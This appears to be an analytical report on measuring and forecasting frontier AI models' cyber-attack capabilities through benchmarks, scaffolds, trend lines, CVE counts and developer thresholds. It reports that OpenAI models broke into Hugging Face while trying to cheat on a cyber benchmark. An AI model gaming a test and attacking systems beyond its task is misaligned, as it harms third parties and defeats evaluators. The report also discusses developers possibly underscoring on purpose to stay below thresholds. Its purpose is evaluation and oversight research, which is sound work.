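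The label pass@12 is ambiguous. OpenAI runs each puzzle 16 times and records "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, one success earns full credit, and the score is equivalent to pass@16. The usual method averages over all possible sets of 12 attempts, so one success in 16 would score 0.75.

The statistical fit can absorb much of this variation because it estimates a separate difficulty for each benchmark. If allowing more tries raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount, the fit assigns the benchmark a lower difficulty and the models' estimated abilities stay the same. Unequal token caps can be harmless for the same reason. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels of its capture-the-flag suite and 50 million on the two harder ones, but Epoch AI enters the four levels as separate components, so each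 has its own difficulty.

Extra tries raise some models' log-odds more than others'. If all tasks are equally hard, 12 tries turn a success rate of 5% into 46% and a rate of 20% into 93%. The log-odds rise by 2.8 for the weaker model and by 4.0 for the stronger one. A steeper fitted slope for the benchmark can account for most of this difference too.

A combined index can't correct for models being tested on the same benchmark under different conditions. In AISI's illustration, a larger token budget raises a model's score from 5% to 30%, which adds 2.1 to its log-odds. If only that model had the larger budget, an ability estimate from a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 would be about 10 index points too high. Adding more benchmarks would reduce the error but not remove it.

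Epoch AI takes some care to avoid this. For AISI's ranges, it uses only results with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its limit of 10 million. Its ExploitBench scores are less consistent. For most models, Epoch AI takes the better result on each flaw from runs with and without "nudging", which slightly changes the scores. It copied the figures for the stronger version of Mythos Preview from the benchmark's website, so they may not have been selected in the same way.

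The fit also can't fully correct for differences in how much models gain from extra tries. The two models with a pass@1 of 20% would look equally able on a component scored by pass@1 and very different on one scored by pass@12. On all five non-cyber benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models generally gained less than older ones when the tester split a fixed budget into ten runs. If the same is true of OpenAI's ranges, pass@16 makes its older models look closer to its newer ones than single attempts would. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI may give each of the 16 attempts a full budget rather than split one budget among them. A flatter slope in the fit would also correct for part of the difference.

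This problem mainly affects OpenAI's models, because the pass@12 and pass@16 results come from OpenAI's system cards. The index values for these models rest partly on at least one success in 12 or 16 attempts, while those for other developers' models rest almost entirely on single attempts. OpenAI could publish the average success rate from the same runs so that readers can check how much this matters.

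### Scaffolds

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index is useful for judging the effect of a scaffold because its standard test provides none. Each model controls an attacker's machine by issuing one command at a time, without a menu of tools. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 in the first edition and Claude Mythos scored 80. Booz Allen then connected Claude Sonnet to software that supplied tools, memory and feedback, and reports that it rivalled Mythos. The Next Web identifies the Sonnet model used as the one that had ranked 15th.

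Booz Allen concludes that a scaffold can matter as much as the model or more, but it doesn't publish a score for the model and scaffold together. Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws. If the scaffold had raised only its intrusion score, to Mythos's 86, its index value would have been 43, far below 80. The comparison therefore probably refers to the intrusion alone. Booz Allen also reports no result for Mythos with the same scaffold. Mythos could already take full control of the network without help, so the test could have shown little further gain.

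A scaffold can narrow the gap between models by doing the difficult work for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares different divisions of labour between model and scaffold in tests outside security. Average scores were highest and the models tied when the scaffold performed every critical step, but their scores differed clearly when the models had to do everything themselves. Likewise, if a cyber scaffold plans the attack and recovers from errors, the score is a weaker measure of the model's own skill at those tasks, though it may still be a good guide to what an attacker with that scaffold could do.

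Scaffolds can also change how models rank. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites research in which differences between scaffolds exceeded differences between models and reversed the models' ranking. Much of the evidence comes from coding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Sonnet 5's two results in Wiz's cyber ranking differ by even more, 17 points.

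No scaffold is best for every task. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested several on 33 Cybench puzzles with one model, alias2-mini, and found that a combination solved more puzzles than any single scaffold. That may be partly because a combination gives the model several attempts. A fair test would compare the combination with the best single scaffold run the same number of times.

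Giving every model the same scaffold, as CAISI does, removes one difference between results but may favour the model that the scaffold suits best. It can also leave a model's limit unknown. After GPT-5.2-Codex failed to carry out full multi-stage attacks, Irregular's *Model Evaluation* noted that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's limit.

### Refusals and safeguards

In the assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI tested closed US models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This makes the comparison with open-weight models more equal because, as UK AISI points out, anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

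Refusals can lower a model's score by more than the gap between a leading model and one far behind it. If all the Cybench tasks were equally hard, the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate after OpenAI verified the testers' account would equal about 730 points on CAISI's scale. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 460 points apart in CAISI's May evaluation.

Whether a model refuses depends on the task and the user as well as the model. In Booz Allen's test, OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while its version for security work carried out the same task. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused tasks in the October update, and in those cases Booz Allen had no privileged account or the developer didn't offer one. According to GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI can make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as high-risk. OpenAI could plausibly flag someone who sends hundreds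 of attack requests, so two testers might get different scores from the same public model.

For measuring capability, treating refusals as missing results is better than counting them as failures, though the estimate then rests on fewer tasks. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring how much the public version helps an ordinary user. Developers can quickly change that result by adjusting the safeguards, without changing the underlying model.

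### Two versions with one name

A model can also change before its public release. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during development, and later received a newer one with the same name.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 completed | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 completed | 3 of 10 completed |
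| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 completed | Not completed |

The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones as often as GPT-5.5 did, and Epoch AI found the two very close in overall cyber ability. People who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were therefore often right about the version in their data, but Anthropic's partner companies had the stronger version.

Epoch AI treats the two checkpoints as separate models. Merging them would have produced a fitted ability between the two, reducing the 7-month lead over the trend. It would also have attributed to the stronger version a CTI-REALM score that only the earlier one had achieved.

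Other rankings could cause the same mistake. Booz Allen's first table lists "Claude Mythos", but the text attributes the best result on the real software flaw to "Claude Mythos-5". Readers could easily mistake the index value of 80 for a result from Mythos Preview. A date and an exact version name beside each score would prevent this.

### Choosing the conditions

There are several ways to make scores comparable, and they suit different purposes:

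| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token budget | Which model does more under the same limit? | Hides gains at larger budgets |
| Equal cost in money | What can someone get for a given sum? | Prices change |
| Score curve over budgets | How does success grow with resources? | Doesn't give a single number |
| Best result under strong elicitation | What could a determined, well-funded user achieve? | Depends on the tester's effort |

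A fixed budget is the simplest choice for tracking progress, if it is large enough for newer models to show what they can do. But runs with equal token counts can use different amounts of resources, because reading text is cheaper than writing it. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) therefore weights each input token by its price relative to an output token, which is 0.17 for GPT-5.4 mini. At that weight, a run that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 counts as about 270,000 output tokens, while a run with those figures reversed counts as about 1,017,000.

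Comparing models at equal spending suits a company with a security budget or an attacker with limited funds. It can narrow a model's lead or change the ranking. In the earlier example, the newer model leads by 13 points when both models have 10 million tokens. If its tokens cost four times as much, the same money buys only 2.5 million, and its lead shrinks to 1 point. The result holds only for current prices, so a price cut could raise a model's score even if its skills haven't changed.

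Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose a run succeeds 2% of the time with a budget of $1, 20% with $4 and 40% with $20. If each run uses its whole budget, a success costs $50, $20 and $50. The $4 budget has the lowest cost per success, but the $20 budget best shows what the model can do.

A full curve contains the most information. Its lower end is relevant to attackers with little money and its upper end to well-resourced groups. The expense is manageable for a single model. AISI's average cost at its limit of 50 million tokens was about $10 per run, so five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost around $3,600. Repeating this for dozens of models and several scaffolds would cost much more. To use a curve in a composite index, someone still has to pick one point or enter several as separate components.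 Entering several would give the benchmark more weight, because the points come from the same tasks.

Strong elicitation means that testers try to get the best possible result, with safeguards off, a large budget and scaffolds adapted to the model. It is the most suitable method when a decision depends on the worst a model could enable. The result is still only a lower bound on capability, because someone else may find a better scaffold. Strong elicitation is a poor basis for ranking models unless the testers put similar effort into each. A developer that spends months adapting a scaffold to its own model will usually get better results from the model than an outsider can in a week.

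An index built from published results, such as the Cyber ECI, can apply these methods only if its sources state their test conditions, and many don't. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reviewed 61 sources of benchmark results, mostly from outside security. It found that 42 didn't state a token budget and 34 didn't state the number of independent attempts per task.

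## How well the score forecasts later capability and real events

A cyber score measures existing models, but people also use it to make two kinds of prediction. Some extend its past trend to predict how later models will score. Others treat a high score as a sign of what will happen outside the tests, such as more break-ins or more flaws found and repaired. Either prediction could be right even if the other is wrong. For example, scores could rise exactly on trend while the number of successful attacks stayed the same because defenders repaired flaws faster.

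### Doubling times and their revisions

Trend estimates can quickly go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published this figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. When it published the new figure in May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

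A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates, Lyptus Research's estimates as reported by The Decoder, and AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks.

| Estimate | Starting point | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
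| Lyptus, 2026 | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The differences compound, so over two years a 30-minute horizon would grow to 4 hours at AISI's November rate and to about 17 hours at its February rate.

Lyptus's two figures come from the same study and differ only in where the trend begins. The horizon in that study grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026. That 360-fold increase is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or roughly one every ten months. Growth since 2024 has been much faster. Both figures describe the past correctly, but a forecaster has to decide which period the future will resemble.

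AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate didn't depend on any single model. But this check only measures how well a line fits the models already in the data, and the next two models were far off the line.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At the February rate, that horizon would have taken roughly 23 months to reach eight hours, but Mythos Preview, released about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved every task of eight hours or more. This comparison overstates how far progress outpaced the trend, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best cyber model of its time. But even if the best model then had a horizon four times as long, reaching eight hours at that rate would have taken about 14 months.

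AISI says the curve is "not a future prediction" and that it can't tell whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In June 2025, Peters estimated a doubling every five months, which is closer to AISI's February figure than AISI's own November figure was. This may be luck, given how weak his figures were for how long tasks take humans.

Evidence since May suggests that rapid progress has continued, but it doesn't establish a new rate. UK AISI published no further doubling time through late October, and it found that raising the token cap changes the apparent rate of frontier progress. After the Astra models solved the Zero Energy range, AISI said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. But AISI's tests could hardly have detected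 a slowdown, because the newest models are at or near the ceiling of both its long tasks and Zero Energy.

### Months ahead of a fitted line

Epoch AI measures how surprising a model's score is by how many months ahead of the trend it is. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the Cyber ECI's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead. An analyst can calculate this lead by fitting a straight line to models' index values by release date, finding the date when the line reaches the new model's value, and counting the months between that date and the model's actual release. Dividing the number of points the model is above the line by the line's rise per month gives the same result.

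Suppose the best models scored 120 in January 2024, 126 in January 2025 and 138 in January 2026, and a new model scores 149 in May 2026. Its lead depends on which models the analyst uses to fit the line:

| Models used for the line | Rise per month | Expected in May 2026 | Lead of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 1.00 | 142 | 7 months |
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 0.75 | 140 | 12 months |
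| 2025, 2026 and the new model | 1.34 | 147 | 2 months |

An earlier start date includes a period of slower progress, which lowers the expected score and makes each extra point equal to more months of progress. Including the new model in the fit pulls the line up towards it. Real fits use more models, so any one choice matters less, but the same effects remain. A line fitted to all models rather than only the record holders would usually be lower, so the leader would look further ahead.

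The choice of scale also affects the lead in months, but only if it changes the relative spacing of scores. Multiplying every index value by two doubles both the gap and the monthly rise, so the lead stays the same. The Cyber ECI's rescaling to two reference models therefore doesn't affect the lead, but switching from percentages to log-odds does. If the best scores on a test were 50%, 73% and 88% at yearly intervals and a model reached 97% six months later, it would be about a month behind a straight line fitted to the percentages but almost 12 months ahead of one fitted to the log-odds.

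A lead also doesn't determine later scores. In the example, models in May 2027 could score 154 if they return to the old line, 161 if they keep the 7-month lead, or 182 if they continue at the pace since January 2026. All three paths fit the data up to May 2026.

### How far behind other models are

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models use either a fitted line or a direct match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses direct matches, comparing the release date of an open-weight model with that of a closed model that has about the same results.

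| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate, published in July 2026, is that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but not DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the cyber range. The gap depends partly on when companies release models, because an open-weight model whose performance falls between that of two closed models has no exact match.

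The estimates from Lyptus (5.7 months) and the Cyber ECI (6–7 months in October) are similar. The October figure may mean that the gap had stopped narrowing, but the methods differ too much to be sure. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), but that was for general capability.

CAISI compares Chinese models with a trend line for leading US models. It found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were level with those of Opus 4.6, which implies a gap of four months, the same as AISI's result on narrow tasks. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest US models but doesn't give the gap in months. Omitting that figure was sensible because, if the US line rose by 40 points a month, the rough margin of error of 114 points calculated earlier for Kimi K3 would equal almost three months in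 either direction.

All these figures show how long ago closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones, which may differ from how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones. Suppose closed models scored 140 in February and 152 in April, and an open-weight model scores 140 in June. The gap is four months, but if open-weight models gain 1.5 points a month, they will reach 152 the following February, ten months after closed models did. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

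The gap between closed and open models may be smaller for attackers in practice than in tests. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 tested closed models without safeguards, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that companies don't serve them that way. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

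### Flaws reported in real software

Companies and open-source projects record known flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI counts the entries rated high or critical from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the count was 142% above its 2025 baseline. In May it was 262% above. Epoch AI later reported about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly count before the announcement.

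The timing fits the jump in cyber scores, but the count is a rough measure. Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* dates each flaw by when an organisation published it, which can be long after someone found it. Anthropic's partners were also using Mythos Preview before April, so some of the flaws it found may be counted in the earlier months. Reporting habits can also change the total. After Linux began assigning its own CVE entries in 2024, it issued them for thousands of routine fixes.

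Even counts for past months can change. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put June's count at more than 3.5 times the previous high. After organisations amended their records, the previous high rose from roughly 440 to 490, and June's count was just over 3 times as large.

Spending is a more serious problem. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave companies access to Mythos Preview, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI started a similar programme. If spending on the search quadrupled and flaws found per dollar rose 25%, the total number of flaws found would rise fivefold. It would also rise fivefold if spending stayed flat and flaws found per dollar rose fivefold, but only this second case would show a huge improvement in the model's skill. Telling the two cases apart would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code.

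Older models did find flaws. According to Intel 471, a security company, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for two weeks in February 2026 and identified 112 issues. Of these, 22 received CVE entries and 14 were high severity. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, found a 563% increase in entries for Google's Chrome browser, one of the largest increases it observed. But Google takes part in Project Glasswing, so this figure also combines the effects of a better model and a larger effort.

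Mythos Preview had a much more modest result on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. Another possible explanation is that curl has few flaws left to find, since it is one of the most heavily audited projects in the world. In that case, like a saturated benchmark, it would give even a much better model little room to outperform earlier tools.

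A count of new flaws can fall while models improve, because the stock of old flaws is limited and every repair reduces it. The count rose by about 61% between June and July, a monthly rate that would multiply it 300-fold if it continued for a year. A fall in 2027 could mean that the software had become safer, or that companies were spending less on finding flaws.

CVE counts are also a poor match for the Cyber ECI because they reflect the discovery of vulnerabilities, while the index mostly measures exploit development. The closest check on exploit development is Anthropic's comparison of two models, which Intel 471 also describes. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times under similar conditions. This is consistent with the jump in the index, but it is another test by the model's developer.

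### From a test range to a defended network

Zero Energy was AISI's most realistic range, but it differed from a company network in ways that help or hinder an attacker. Help Net Security lists most of the differences below. The last column is a judgement about their likely effect.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Common situation in companies | Range easier or harder than reality? |
|---|---|---|
| No security team responding | Some have a team watching for intruders | Easier |
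| Start inside the network | An outside attacker must first get in | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Some have it on | Easier |
| No old, neglected systems | Many have some | Harder |
| No real users | Staff make mistakes and fall for tricks | Harder |
| No cloud services | Most use them for logins and security | Unclear |

The lack of a security team could matter more than everything else in the table. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then stop the attack. A model that could complete every step would still succeed only 19% of the time. Neither range measures this chance, so two models with the same score could have very different success rates against a defended network if one is more likely to be detected.

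The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design of Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

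AISI plans to narrow part of the gap. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next version of the simulation will have better network isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Comparing results from the two would show how much of a model's success depends on already having access to the network.

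### Attacks with AI involvement

*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that until 2025, documented criminal use of language models was mostly assistive: writing better phishing messages, speeding up malware development, translating, and researching targets. Most of this requires little skill at exploit development, so a cyber index would predict it only weakly.

CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, reported that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in a year and that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they breached to others (Security Today, 2026). The 89% figure depends on how CrowdStrike recognises AI use, and it includes attacks in which AI only wrote the message meant to trick the victim.

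Faster attacks aren't necessarily due to AI either. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) looked at how long criminals who break into a network take to hand it over to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. The median fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report attributes the drop to the first group now often installing the second group's malware during the break-in. This change in how criminals cooperate would have happened at any level of AI skill.

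The clearest evidence that test results carry over to real systems comes from accidents. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark. They chained at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that models could do this. That is probably right, but it made the comparison after the event, when it is easy to pick the tests that fit.

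The accident also makes low scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it took part in a successful attack on a real company. The stronger model involved may have done the hardest work, but a score of zero on a difficult range still doesn't guarantee that a model can't harm less protected networks.

It is harder to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face reported that using AI cut one part of its investigation from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that such accounts don't establish a measured advantage for either side, because there is no common measure of the speed of attack and defence.

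The Straits Times reports that by December 2026, AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an attack. Neither report explains what the AI did, so we can't tell whether the attackers needed a leading model or just one that could write a convincing email. Three attacks are also too few to show whether break-ins become more common as scores rise.

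The number of attacks also depends on factors a score doesn't measure, such as how many attackers there are, how often they try and what they can gain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how AI would change the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year. For less capable models, they broadly agreed on real but limited gains. For the most capable models, they disagreed about whether faster technical work would lead to more attempts or the risk of being caught would deter attackers. The link between scores and events is therefore least certain for the most capable models.

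### Predictions made in advance

Almost all the evidence above compares scores with results that people already knew. In a fair test, a forecaster would publish predictions before the results exist, use benchmarks left out of the original fit, and score every prediction, including the failures.

To test the Cyber ECI's forecasts, Epoch AI could freeze the index on a given date, run several existing models on a new benchmark to estimate its difficulty and slope, and then predict how models released later will score on it, with 90% intervals. About nine in ten results should fall inside the intervals. The predictions should also beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that each new model matches the previous leader. If the general index predicted the new cyber scores equally well, the Cyber ECI would add nothing to the forecast.

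The nearest real example is AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If AISI had given its prediction a probability of 90%, it would have scored 0.81, and at 60% it would have scored 0.36.

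AISI's forecasting errors have all been underestimates. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports AISI's statement that progress in 2026 outpaced its forecasts even though it kept raising them during the year. The miss on the range is weak evidence by itself, and the router error made the range easier than the one AISI had in mind. The misses also aren't independent, since they involve one institute and a few models, but together they suggest that AISI's methods were too cautious for 2026.

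Predictions about real attacks are harder to score. When CrowdStrike published its annual report in February 2026, its executive Adam Meyers predicted that within three to nine months there would be an explosion in attackers using AI to find and exploit unknown flaws, according to CyberScoop. That period ended in November. Without a definition of "explosion" or a count of such attacks, nobody can say whether he was right. The surge in CVE entries doesn't settle it, because they record disclosed flaws, whether or not attackers used them.

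Haigh's forecast is easier to check. He cites a gap of 4 to 6 months for open-weight models and expects them to have cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. Counting that gap from GPT-6 Astra's release gives a date between January and March, so "during 2027" allows for a delay. AISI could test the forecast by running each leading open-weight model on the version of Zero Energy that Astra solved, with the same token budget.

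## Using the score in decisions about models

A capability threshold is the level at which a developer or government commits to act, such as by restricting access to a model or strengthening its safeguards. A single score for each model would make such a threshold easy to state and check, but the leading developers define their cyber thresholds in words, without using an index value.

### How developers and governments decide

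OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The table paraphrases these thresholds and those of two other developers, as of January 2026, from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A "hardened" system has strong, up-to-date protection.

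| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
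| Anthropic | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also covers smaller developers. Magic, an AI start-up, comes closest to a numerical threshold. One of its conditions is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. Meta refers to a type of test, complex capture-the-flag tasks, and requires the reliability of a professional, but it doesn't set a score.

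The Frontier Model Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a single evaluation is unlikely to be enough. It names five abilities to check: planning attacks, discovering unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking hardened targets autonomously. It advises developers to consider these together, as an index does, but it gives no weights and says the right combination of evidence is still unclear. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process.

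A single test can serve as a warning. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026.

Governments come closer to using an index. CAISI and UK AISI published an aggregate score for Kimi K3, but they did not tie any action to a particular score. They based their main statement about danger, that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, on the model's one complete run of The Last Ones. UK AISI also reports separate results for other models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6%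 for Mythos Preview, and lists GPT-5.5's results on two cyber ranges separately.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Before reaching a final finding, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. It published the final finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and at first restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

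The benchmarks alone could not have settled the question. OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for the High threshold because they were saturated, and it suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes tests on real software. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. It had web access and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. Experts supervised the runs for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra took control of a browser build that turned out to lack some standard protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

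These results are strong evidence of autonomous exploitation, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI published detailed results for two. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used databases and phones, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular had also switched off one of the main protections in its browser test. The two sets of tests are hard to compare because Irregular ran its tests without internet access and may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened". The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no agreed standard for what counts as good protection.

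OpenAI therefore had to judge how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes a system hardened. It could not have settled either question with an index value. The written threshold also left OpenAI discretion over its response. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI paused some training in August and restarted its largest run on 28 August, after setting new requirements but four days before it announced the final finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework.

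### The argument for a cut-off

Expert judgement is slow and hard for outsiders to check, and the company that makes the judgement earns money from releasing the model. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. A cut-off on a published index would at least be precise and known in advance. The argument for acting on one has four premises:

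1. The index measures the ability that the threshold concerns.
2. The test conditions come close to what a capable attacker could get from the model.
3. Index values are comparable across models and over time.
4. A cut-off on the scale marks a change in expected harm.

### An average model with one dangerous skill

The first premise fails if a model is average overall but exceptional at one dangerous step. The table shows two invented models' success rates at each of four steps of an attack.

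| Step | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 35% | 60% |
| Developing an exploit | 90% | 60% |
| Spreading through the network | 40% | 60% |
| Avoiding detection | 35% | 60% |
| Average | 50% | 60% |

A developer using a cut-off score of 55 would restrict the generalist and release the specialist without extra safeguards. But someone who already has a list of unpatched flaws would get far more help from the specialist.

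Cyber scores tend to rise together across all models, which would suggest that such models are rare, but the relation is weaker among the best models, which are the ones a threshold is for. Combining the scores with a geometric mean would make the problem worse, since it gives the specialist only 46. A formula dominated by the highest score, like the one Irregular uses to rate difficulty, would catch the specialist, but an index like that is close to a rule that acts on any single severe ability.

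An index also won't rise when a model improves only at skills the index doesn't test. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, compared existing tests with the stages of real attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They found that evaluations often neglect avoiding detection and keeping access to a compromised system.

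### What an attacker could get from the model

Most benchmarks give a model much less time and computing power than a determined attacker would. ExploitGym's original limit is two hours per attempt, while Astra's successful attack on the official browser release took 41 hours in total. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, and even strong elicitation can only raise that bound.

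The right test conditions also depend on the decision. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer needs one index value measured without safeguards to decide whether a model needs them, and another measured with safeguards to decide whether they are good enough for release.

A cut-off would also give developers a reason to score low. They could do this without falsifying anything, by using a smaller token budget, a simple scaffold or fewer attempts, and each choice could look reasonable on its own. Averaging over many tests offers only limited protection. A developer could take 3 points off an equal-weight average of 20 tests by losing 3 points on each, a drop that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. Having an outside institute run the tests under conditions fixed in advance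 would remove most of this freedom.

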